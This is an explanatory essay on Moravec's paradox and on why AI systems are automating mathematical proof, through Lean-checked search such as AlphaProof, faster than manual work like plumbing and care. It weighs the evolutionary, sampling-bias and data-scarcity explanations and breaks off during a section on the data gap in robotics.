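# Why machines find proofs easier than plumbing: human intuitions of difficulty and the automation of reasoning and manual work

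## The question and the observation behind it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers match adults at reasoning tests more easily than they match infants at perception and movement. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who published it in 1988, though other researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) made much the same point in that decade. The observation helps in predicting which kinds of work machines will take over, and in what order. AI systems now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, while robots still fail at repairs and care work that ordinary workers do every day. This contradicts people's tendency to assume that work which is hard for humans will be hard to automate.

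At the end of 2026, a machine is more likely to succeed at proving a lemma than at replacing a leaking valve under an unfamiliar sink or turning a frail patient in bed to prevent pressure sores. A lemma is a minor result that a mathematician needs on the way to a larger one. Most people would call proving it by far the hardest of the three tasks, since few of them could even follow the question, while plumbers and care workers do the other two routinely.

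### What "hard" can mean

A good deal of the argument over this mismatch comes from using one word for three things.

Human-intuitive difficulty is how hard a task seems to people, who judge it by the effort it takes or by how few can do it well. These two measures don't always agree, so human-intuitive difficulty is not quite a single scale. Proving the lemma scores high on both. Turning a patient takes strength and care and strains the back, but most adults could learn to do it, so it scores high on effort and low on rarity.

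Technical difficulty is how much data, computing and invention it takes to get a machine to do a task at all. It can drop suddenly when somebody finds a new method, even if the task feels just as hard to a person as before.

Economic difficulty is how far a machine that can do a task is from doing it reliably and more cheaply than a worker. If a robot replaced the valve nine times out of ten and flooded the kitchen on the tenth, its makers would have overcome the technical difficulty, but no plumbing firm would buy it. With the lemma, a failure rate of one in ten, or even nine in ten, is tolerable because a proof checker can reject the bad attempts before anyone relies on them. A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that mechanically verifies whether each step of a formal proof follows. Physical failures can't be filtered out this way, because a patient who falls from a hospital bed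 may be hurt before anyone can check the machine's work.

A roboticist with a video of a machine loading a dishwasher and an economist who points out that no restaurant has bought the machine may both be right. The video is evidence about technical difficulty, and the lack of sales is evidence about economic difficulty. Neither has much to do with how hard people find loading a dishwasher.

### Theorems first, blocks later

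The mismatch is as old as AI. In December 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". According to the memoir *Allen Newell* (National Academies Press), people usually regard this program as the birth of the field. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) explained that the program relied on heuristics much like those psychologists had observed in people solving problems. Heuristics are rules of thumb that shorten a search, whereas a systematic procedure would have tried every possibility in order.

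Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw tried the Logic Theorist on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead set out to derive mathematics from logic. According to the online history *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the three men then wrote up the result with the program as a co-author, but the journal rejected it.

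The program worked in a very small world. It started from symbols that a person had already typed in, and it had a handful of rules for rearranging them. It didn't have to see or touch anything, or deal with surprises. The theorems had prestige because they came from a forbidding book that few people could read. Their human-intuitive difficulty was therefore high, but their technical difficulty was low enough for a computer of the 1950s to handle.

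Simon drew a forecast from this kind of work. In 1960, he tried to picture the economy of 1985 in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of a business school. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the essay at length. Simon expected flexible thinking to be automated before flexible handling. Of automating the brain's capacity to solve problems and deal with information, he wrote that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". He was more cautious about the body: "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs."

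By "much further" Simon did not mean very far, since elsewhere in the essay he predicted that in well under twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation. He was roughly right about the order but badly wrong about the dates. When Langlois looked back in 2002, robots were still far from matching human perception and movement, and whether computers had duplicated human thinking depended on what counted as duplication.

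Simon also argued that work would be divided by comparative advantage rather than absolute capability, with each task going to whoever is relatively better at it. This part of the essay has held up better. Suppose computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. Simon expected firms to employ proportionally fewer bookkeepers and *more* stenographers, even though the machine is faster at both jobs. The argument assumes that machine time is scarce, so that an hour spent on dictation is an hour not spent on arithmetic. It no longer holds if machines are cheap enough to do everything. Simon's list of people's greatest remaining advantages in 1960 included the flexible use of their senses and hands, legs that could cross rough ground, and the brain as a general problem-solver. The last item seems slightly at odds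 with the prediction that machines would match the brain at this within ten years. Langlois reconciles the two by reading the list as a claim about relative strengths, not about what machines could never do.

Another idea in the essay matters for valves and patients. A designer who wants a machine to cope with a complicated world can make the machine more adaptable or make the world simpler. Simon wrote, "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." Langlois illustrates this with the American West. Explorers crossed it on foot, relying on adaptable human legs. Railway companies later laid track, which removed nearly all the variation that a locomotive would otherwise have had to handle. Langlois thinks changing the surroundings is almost always cheaper. A factory owner can do that, but a plumber's customer, who has one sink, mostly can't.

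By 1965, according to *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford University attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that reasoning programs could see and handle objects. Moravec described the result as a shock. The reasoning programs performed about as well and as quickly as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed outright. He judged this much worse than the performance of a six-month-old child.

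Twenty years of work narrowed the gap less than one might have hoped. By then, Moravec's university had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable. Manipulation, the handling of objects with a robot arm and gripper or hand, had made real progress. A three-fingered hand at MIT could hold and orient bolts and eggs, and a system at the research institute SRI International could pick out a wanted part from a jumble. These systems were slow, and Moravec thought that a useful general-purpose robot would need a computer about a thousand times as powerful as those in robots at the time.

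Moravec had stated the general pattern three years earlier, in the book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to show "adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has had far longer to perfect seeing and moving than reasoning.

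Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, had approached the matter through introspection. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best", he wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986), adding that people notice simple mental processes that work badly more than complex ones that work perfectly. His remark is about people, not machines, but it gives a reason to distrust effort as a measure of how much computation a task involves. Picking an egg out of a refrigerator feels effortless because we aren't aware of the work the brain is doing. It doesn't follow that every task that feels effortless is hard for a machine, or that every task we struggle with is easy for one, though later writers have sometimes made that inference.

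### Rules that nobody can state

Economists call a related obstacle Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can recognise a friend in a crowd without being able to describe the arrangement of the friend's eyes, nose and mouth. Tacit knowledge is know-how of this sort, which people use but cannot fully put into words.

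In the 2014 paper "Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth", the MIT economist David Autor used this idea to explain why employment had grown at the top and bottom of the wage scale and shrunk in between. To automate a task in the traditional way, a programmer has to write down every step, which is impossible if the people who do the task cannot say what the steps are. Computers had therefore replaced people mainly in routine work with explicit procedures, such as clerical work and repetitive production, much of which paid middling wages.

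On Autor's account, two different kinds of work resisted automation. One was abstract work that calls for problem-solving, intuition, creativity or persuasion, typical of managers and professionals. The other was manual and service work, which calls for adapting to the situation, recognising things by sight, understanding speech and dealing with people in person. Polanyi's paradox therefore applies to mental as well as physical work. A trial lawyer's sense of a jury is as tacit as a plumber's sense of how much force a corroded nut will take, so an economist in 2014 who went by tacitness alone would have expected both kinds of work to keep resisting automation.

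Systems that learn from examples weaken the obstacle, as Autor recognised, because they don't need a written rule. To build a program that recognises faces, an engineer collects many photographs labelled with the right names. A neural network, which is a large web of adjustable numbers, guesses the name for each picture, and an algorithm changes the numbers so that the next guess is slightly less wrong. After millions of these corrections, the network can recognise faces, even though the engineer still can't explain how it is done and never had to.

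Reinforcement learning can train a system without correct answers to copy. The system makes attempts, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. The AI company DeepMind used both imitation and reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go from records of human games and then from playing against itself. In 2016, it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Strong Go players often explain a move by saying that it looked right, so AlphaGo was a clear case of a machine acquiring a skill whose rules nobody had written down. Foundation models extend the approach. They are large neural networks that developers train on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and then use for many different tasks. They now routinely understand ordinary language, which Autor had counted among the obstacles.

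Learning systems change what a forecaster should ask about a task. Whether anybody can state the rules now matters less than whether there are enough recorded examples or an easy way to score attempts. People have written down billions of sentences, but hardly anyone has recorded what the hand feels just before a seized nut gives way. Writing a sentence and loosening a nut are both tacit skills, so tacitness alone can't explain why machines have acquired the first so much faster than the second.

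### Three claims that share a name

People who cite Moravec's paradox may mean any of three claims, and the same evidence can support one claim and count against another.

The boldest is the inversion claim, which holds that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Language Instinct* (1994), summed up thirty-five years of work on AI as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Moravec's rough estimates from 1991 fit this claim well. He reckoned that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess or theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. If the claim were true, forecasters could predict automation very well by reversing the human ranking of difficulty. The claim ought to hold within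 manual work too, so that robots would master eye surgery before they could tidy a bedroom.

The poor-guide claim is more modest. It holds that knowing how hard people find a task does little to help a forecaster predict how hard it will be for a machine. Many tasks may be hard for both people and machines, or easy for both. Each of these tasks is evidence against inversion but is compatible with the poor-guide claim. A few striking contrasts between chess and what toddlers can do aren't enough to distinguish the two claims. That requires a broad sample of tasks, chosen without regard to which claim they support.

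The last claim, the lag claim, is that physical work will be automated later than reasoning. Simon's essay contains an early version of it. Because the claim compares when different kinds of work will be automated, it could be true even if, within each kind, the tasks that people find hardest were also the last to be automated. It depends on economic difficulty as much as on technical difficulty, because a robot that works in a laboratory must still be put to use elsewhere before it automates any work.

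The early record does not fit the lag claim neatly. Some of the failures of programs in 1991 had nothing to do with physical work. Moravec's example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Robots were also already spray-painting and spot-welding cars by then, decades before any machine could write a decent letter, although they worked in places that engineers had arranged around them. The lag claim is therefore defensible only if it is limited to physical work in unstructured settings, which nobody has arranged for machines, such as a private kitchen, a building site or the space under a sink.

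## The evolutionary explanation and the charge of selective examples

Moravec argued that automation of physical work in unstructured settings lags behind automation of reasoning because natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but has barely started on abstract thought. Critics reply that there is less to explain than people suppose, because those who cite Moravec's paradox tend to overlook the tasks that don't fit it.

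### Old skills and new ones

Moravec made the evolutionary argument in *Robots That Rove* (1984), four years before *Mind Children*. He estimated that the senses and muscle control were a billion years old and that common-sense reasoning was about a million. He called deep thinking "little more than a parlor trick", which a few people had learned to do over a few thousand years. In the later book he put the age of abstract thought at up to 100,000 years. These dates are rough. Moravec himself wrote in 1984 that the most complicated animals of a billion years ago resembled hydras and had neither brains nor eyes, so half a billion years is a fairer age for anything like human seeing and moving. Perception would still have had 5,000 times as long to evolve as abstract thought.

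On this argument, the brain is more efficient at older skills because evolution has had longer to refine them. Moravec imagined taking one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons and rewiring them as an adding circuit. The circuit could sum a thousand numbers a second, and a whole brain built this way would be 100,000 times as fast as an average computer of 1984. People are slow at sums because evolution arranged their neurons for other purposes. Moravec thought the neurons used for seeing and moving already work about as efficiently as the imaginary adder. A computer controlling a robot therefore faces much stronger competition from the brain than a computer doing arithmetic does.

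This made the paradox largely a matter of processing power. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec tried to estimate the brain's power from that of the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection. He scaled this up to the whole 1,500-gram brain and got about 100 trillion instructions a second, an extrapolation he called risky.

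### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thought that Moravec had noticed something important but that a skill's age alone could not explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) tried to work out what evolution could have contributed to which skills.

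Erdil began with the brain's computing power. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each passes on a signal between 1 and 100 times a second. Counting each signal as one arithmetic operation gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. The low end matches Moravec's figure from 2000, and the whole range is roughly what a single Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Erdil wrote, can do. A shortage of processing power may explain why robots struggled in 1984, but it can't explain much of the difficulty they have now.

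By the age of 30 a person has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so everything the brain has learned by then has taken between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Erdil estimated that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least this much computation, and far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. If they still do worse than people at something, he concluded, the brain must have a better algorithm for it.

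The size of the genome limits what kind of help evolution can have given. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes 2 bits to record because there are four possibilities. That makes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* gives the same number of bits and compares it to an old compact disc. Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes is too low, but his argument still holds, because the synapses hold about 130,000 times as much as the genome, rather than the 250,000 times his figure implies. The genome therefore cannot contain the contents of an adult brain. It has room for the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some instincts, and the rest must come from a lifetime of experience.

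This amends Moravec's 1988 claim that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". In Erdil's account, people inherit mostly a very good way of learning to see and move.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had started from the same bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He calculated that just recording which neuron each synapse leads to would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. He agreed that the genome must therefore contain rules for wiring rather than a wiring diagram, but thought that compact rules could produce a great deal of innate behaviour. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

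Zador and his colleagues later showed that something like this is possible in artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they trained a small "genome" network to generate the connections of a larger network that reads handwritten digits. The larger network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one 1,973, a 322-fold compression. Before any training of its own, the larger network read 94% of the digits correctly, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. A simulated running animal performed excellently from the start at 4.9-fold compression and somewhat worse at higher compression. These compression factors are far below 130,000, but the results show that some content can survive compression, so Erdil's division between an inherited algorithm and learned content is too sharp.

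The correction supports Moravec's argument more than it weakens it. If walking is partly innate, then an estimate of difficulty based on one lifetime's learning leaves out what had already evolved, and it leaves out the most for the oldest skills.

Erdil expected the brain to have its best algorithms for old skills in which improvement made an animal more likely to leave descendants. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it helps an animal little if the rest of its species is bad at it. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for evolution to have refined it much. He therefore expected machines to take over mathematical research, software engineering, novel-writing and parts of senior management before they could replace car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. Mathematical research and software engineering have since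 gone much as he expected. He saw the obstacle as dexterity rather than working in person, which teachers and pharmacists also do in jobs that don't demand much dexterity.

Erdil acknowledged that this was speculative. More time for selection helps only if there is a better design left to find, and evolution might have reached the best one early. He took the poor performance of AI systems at some tasks as evidence, though not decisive, that better designs exist. This argument is slightly circular, since that poor performance is what he set out to explain.

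A bigger weakness, at least for manual work, is the inference that if the brain outperforms machines with more computing and more data, it must have better algorithms. This works for text but not for touch, because there are so few recordings of touch for machines to learn from. The brain may be better at loosening a seized nut because it has more data, and evolution may not be needed to explain the difference.

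### Why a skill that everyone has looks easy

Erdil also argued that people misjudge difficulty because they rate a task by comparing people with each other, asking how far the best are ahead of the average or how far they themselves are behind the best. This is the part of human-intuitive difficulty that depends on how few people can do a task well. But in his view, strong natural selection removes differences between people. Nobody's genes give them a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, whereas one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. So people rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles, which Erdil thought was the exact reverse of the true order.

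Moravec (1998) had come close to this idea when he considered chess computers, which reached world-champion strength with about a thirtieth of the processing power he estimated for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. At an unnatural task like chess, a few people use much more of their brain's power than everyone else does.

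Erdil turned the explanation into a forecasting rule, the variance proxy. The larger the gap on a task between the median person and the best people after equal training, the sooner we should expect machines to do it. He offered the rule as one signal among many and warned that it doesn't always work. Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) later used the spread in people's performance as one of four factors to score how automatable a task is.

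### The tasks that nobody mentions

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody had ever tested the paradox and that it has no predictive power. A researcher could test it by rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plotting one rating against the other, but the sample would be difficult to choose.

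Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers deal with thousands of these, and they attract little notice. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and most serious researchers avoid them because they expect no progress. The tasks that get attention are easy for one and hard for the other. Playing soccer comes easily to people and is a good test for robots. Searching the web is impossible for a person and so useful that companies spend fortunes on making machines better at it.

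A hypothetical case shows how much selective examples can distort the picture. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is then 0, so a forecaster can't use how hard a task is for people to predict how hard it is for machines. Now suppose that people talk about all 50 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 5 of the 25 in each matching group.

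| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 25 tasks, 5 discussed | 25 tasks, 25 discussed |
| **Hard for people** | 25 tasks, 25 discussed | 25 tasks, 5 discussed |

The correlation in a table like this is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two mismatched cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. For the discussed tasks, every total is 30, so the correlation is (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) ÷ 900, or −0.67. A forecaster who relied on the discussed tasks would predict that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. That prediction would be correct for 25 of the 30 hard tasks that people discuss, but for only 25 of the 50 hard tasks that exist.

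The same bias can make a positive correlation look negative. With 35 tasks in each matching cell and 15 in each mismatched one, the true correlation is +0.4. If people again discuss only a fifth of the matching tasks but all the mismatched ones, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.36.

A contributor to an online forum had earlier made a similar complaint, blaming the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the contributor's view, the examples from the 1980s support only the poor-guide claim, which people have wrongly inflated into the inversion claim. Newell (1983), looking back on the field's early decades, had already called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals are hard. He traced the myth to a split in the 1950s between researchers working on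 problem solving and those working on pattern recognition.

Some of the selection is deliberate. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes how researchers designed new tests around tasks that people found easy and AI still did badly. One was the Winograd schema challenge, a set of simple questions that require common sense. Several systems had mastered it by 2020. Such tests are useful for spurring progress, but their results would always confirm the paradox until AI systems learned to pass them.

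Narayanan's argument has gaps too. A biased sample could produce the pattern, but that doesn't show that the pattern is absent. Researchers also haven't avoided every problem that is hard for both people and machines. Protein folding was one such problem for decades, and they kept working on it until a machine largely solved it. Finally, there is no natural list of all tasks. Measuring brightness could count as one task or as a thousand, and the correlation would change with the count.

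A forecaster of automation can narrow the list to tasks that employers pay people to do. This list is also biased, because it leaves out tasks that people can't do and tasks that machines now do cheaply, such as adding up columns of figures. But it is the relevant list for this purpose, and it excludes tasks such as playing tic-tac-toe.

### Tests that rate the same tasks for people and models

A few recent studies do something like what Narayanan asked for, within a limited range of tasks. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three families of models on arithmetic problems, mazes, rook puzzles, Minesweeper and Sudoku. The correlation between a problem's difficulty for people and for a model averaged 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were hardly any higher, at 0.60 to 0.72. Some of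 the individual estimates are imprecise. For GPT on Sudoku, the correlation was only 0.17, and the data are compatible with values from −0.32 to 0.58.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, measured human difficulty by the time a person would probably need. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of those that would take between half an hour and two hours and 44.4% of shorter ones. The two kinds of difficulty therefore rise together, but many short tasks were still hard for the agents, often because they had to read a screen closely or interact with it many times.

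*CogToM* (2026) found a similar mixture when it tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. On most types of question, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed. But on one cluster, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged between 30% and 80%, and on some questions where the experts agreed completely, the models scored below 30%. Agreement is an imperfect measure of ease, since experts may also disagree because a question is ambiguous.

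These results count against the inversion claim, which predicts negative correlations. But they don't count against a gap between reasoning and manual work, because every task takes place in text or on a screen. For example, three reasoning tasks might score 5, 6 and 7 for human difficulty and 1, 2 and 3 for machine difficulty, while three manual tasks score 1, 2 and 3 for people and 5, 6 and 7 for machines. Within each kind, the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines, and the correlation is +1. Across all six tasks, it is −0.71. Moravec compared reasoning with perception and movement, so a study of Sudoku grids can't test his claim.

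### Whether reasoning comes apart from the rest

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, which planned the actions of Shakey, a robot from about 1970. It could work out, for example, that Shakey should fetch a ramp to reach a block on a platform. Such programs worked only in closed domains, where someone had specified all the rules. Elsewhere, reasoning needs common sense, which people who cite the paradox usually list as easy for humans and hard for machines. If so, open-ended reasoning must also be hard for machines, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for them to master first.

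This objection is stronger against STRIPS than against foundation models. Foundation models have no bodies, yet they have learned a good deal of common sense from text, enough to follow an ordinary conversation. Narayanan may well be right that reasoning requires common sense, but the two together seem to need little perception or movement, which is enough to support the lag claim. This also raises a problem for Moravec's view that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

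Computer vision is a more damaging example for the evolutionary account. Few skills are older or more useful to an animal than recognising things by sight, and people used to cite it as a standard example of something machines couldn't do. Performance then improved sharply in about 2012. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children*, but researchers had only recently begun to run neural networks on graphics chips. Machines became good at naming the objects in photographs roughly ten years before they could hold a fluent conversation, even though language evolved much later than sight. Erdil can answer that labelled photographs were plentiful, and his theory does allow abundant data to make up for a worse algorithm. But if either age or data can decide the order in which machines acquire skills, the theory will fit almost any order unless someone specifies beforehand how much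 weight each should have.

### What survives

The inversion claim fails. Where researchers have measured how hard the same tasks are for humans and for machines, the two difficulties mostly rise together. We would expect selective memory to produce the famous contrasts even if the two were unrelated.

Human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty across different kinds of task, but it is usually informative within one kind. Knowing which Minesweeper boards people find harder helps predict which ones a model will get wrong, but knowing that people find Minesweeper harder than tying their shoelaces doesn't help predict which of the two a machine will master first. Erdil rejects the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. He thinks that brains and artificial networks work on similar principles, and that the correlation would be visible if natural selection hadn't favored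 such a peculiar set of abilities.

Neither side has settled the lag claim. The sampling argument is about tasks in general and largely doesn't address it. The history of vision is relevant because it shows that a lag of decades can end within a few years. Narayanan applies this lesson to robotics, where he thinks the paradox has given people false comfort, although he also expects new capabilities to spread slowly once they exist. The evolutionary story may explain a lag, but a shortage of data would explain one equally well.

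The variance proxy is testable in principle, and some evidence bears on it. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) measured how much workers in the same job differ in output. Excluding sales jobs, the standard deviation was about 19% of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. People do differ more at mentally demanding work, as Erdil supposed. But the proxy implies that the jobs with the widest spread should be automated first, and for decades the opposite happened. As Autor described, computers took over routine work long before they could do much of what managers and professionals do.

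The biology behind the proxy is weak as well. Relative to their averages, traits closely tied to survival and reproduction have about ten times as much heritable variation as body measurements, probably because more genes affect them. Geneticists had once expected strong selection to use up this variation. People can also be alike at a task because the task is easy. Almost everyone can count to twenty, for example, and so could the earliest computers. A narrow spread may mean that evolution has perfected a skill or that the task is trivial, and the spread alone doesn't show which.

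Erdil drew the proxy from chess, language and muscle control, whose order of automation everybody already knew, so to that extent he fitted it after the fact. His list of occupations was a real forecast, but its successes in mathematics and software have other possible explanations, because both fields also have abundant written material and attempts that a computer can check. Tasks for which the explanations make different predictions would be better evidence. Nearly everyone can understand speech or drive a car adequately, so the variance proxy predicts that both will be automated late, whereas a theory based on data predicts that they will be automated early because recordings of both are plentiful. Machines could transcribe speech long before they could write a passable novel, and driverless cars are already on the roads, which favours the theory based on data.

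## Why attempts at a proof are cheap and attempts at a repair are not

If data decides the order in which machines acquire skills, it matters why developers can get so much more of it for proofs than for repairs. One reason is that mathematicians write their work down and plumbers mostly don't. The bigger reason is that a machine can produce its own data by making attempts and keeping the ones that work, which costs far less in mathematics than in plumbing.

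### A small proof, step by step

To prove something in Lean, a user types in a statement and the facts it assumes. Lean displays the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and the user supplies steps until no goal is left. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example in which the known fact is a = b and the goal is b = a. The user completes the proof in one step by applying the rule that equality works in both directions.

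A slightly longer example shows how a machine searches. Let p and q be any two statements, and suppose there is already a proof of each, labelled hp and hq. The goal is "q and p", which Lean writes as q ∧ p. A model might proceed like this:

| Step the model proposes | What Lean does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `constructor` | Accepts the step and splits the goal in two | q, p |
| `exact hp` | Rejects the step, because hp proves p and the current goal is q | q, p |
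| `exact hq` | Accepts the step | p |
| `exact hp` | Accepts the step | none |

The rejected step left the goals unchanged, and the error message identified what was wrong. The model could have made the same mistake a thousand times and still finished the proof.

Lean checks only that a step is legal, and a legal step may not help complete the proof. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a small prover of this kind, and in a typical run 18% of the otherwise valid steps led back to a goal that the search had already met on the same path. A prover therefore needs a way to estimate which legal steps are promising, and it gets this from training.

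### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, the best-known example of such training. AlphaProof's developers first had to find enough problems, since people had written very little mathematics in Lean. They adapted Gemini, Google's language model, to translate ordinary problems into Lean statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports that about 1 million problems became about 80 million formal statements. The translations didn't need to be accurate, because a garbled version of a theorem is still a definite statement that the system could practise proving or disproving.

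Chen and Jiang describe the loop that followed. A neural network reads the current goals and proposes several steps. Lean runs each one and discards the illegal ones. The network also estimates how many steps remain from each new position. The search concentrates on the positions that look closest to a finished proof but still spends some time on less explored ones. Each step subtracts a point, so the shortest proofs score highest. If a step splits the goal in two, the score counts only the longer branch.

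Whenever the search completes a proof, the proof's steps become training examples, and the network becomes more likely to propose similar steps in similar positions. It can then solve harder problems, which supply harder examples. The developers prioritized problems that the network only sometimes solved, since it learns little from problems it always solves.

For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof also ran this loop on variations of the contest problems. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

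Each attempt took little computation, but the training as a whole took a great deal. Kripner and Straka put the reinforcement learning at 80,000 TPU-days, or 219 years on a single TPU, Google's own AI chip. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days, and the extra practice took about 500 TPU-days for each test problem. DeepMind could finish in a reasonable time because the attempts ran on many chips at once and nobody had to watch them.

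The price has since fallen steeply. Kripner and Straka trained their own prover with about one 63,000th of AlphaProof's computation. However, it solved only half of a set of fairly easy competition problems, and they relied on translations that others had paid for. General-purpose models have made more difference. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model whose weights anyone can download, in a simple loop with Lean. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, it matched AlphaProof's score of 50 with an estimated spending limit of less than $0.30 a problem. In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the model on 672 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. It proved 670 of them at an average of $0.17 each at list prices, counting failed attempts.

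AlphaProof's elaborate search may matter less than the checker. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) compared a complicated system that could use AlphaProof with a basic one in which a language model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The basic system eventually proved everything the complicated one had, though it cost more on the hardest problems. Provers are also still being trained on verified attempts. *OProver* (2026) describes a corpus of 6.86 million proofs that Lean has accepted. Each generation of the prover adds new proofs to the corpus, and the next generation is trained on them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI had released Lean-checked solutions to ten open problems by August 2026.

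### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A robot's training usually begins with an operator steering its arm by remote control through a task, such as moving a banana across a table, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Each recording is one demonstration. To record another, the operator has to put the banana back and start again.

Developers use many such recordings to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The first was Google's RT-2, from 2023. Google's researchers took a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it further on 130,000 demonstrations (Williams 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The model predicts a short series of numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. It is trained much like a model that recognises faces in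 labelled photographs, except that the correct answer is the movement the operator made when the image was recorded.

Starting from a language model saved a lot of work. RT-2 had already learned from text and pictures what a banana is and what "move" means, but it still needed robot data to learn how to move. A year earlier, another Google system, SayCan, had used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, but separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into motion. According to Williams, producing the motion turned out to be the harder part of many tasks.

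When a robot learns by copying an operator, small errors can build up, a weakness that learning from scored attempts does not share. If the arm drifts slightly from the path the operator would have taken, the camera shows a scene unlike any in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse and the arm drifts further. Skilled operators can make the problem worse, because if they never drop a nut, the recordings won't show how to pick one up from the back of a cupboard. The largest version of RT-2 was also too slow to react when something slipped, issuing only one to three commands a second even with four AI chips outside the robot.

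### The size of the data gap

Language models had an enormous head start. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that their developers could draw on the web and a substantial fraction of all the books ever written, all of which people had produced for other purposes.

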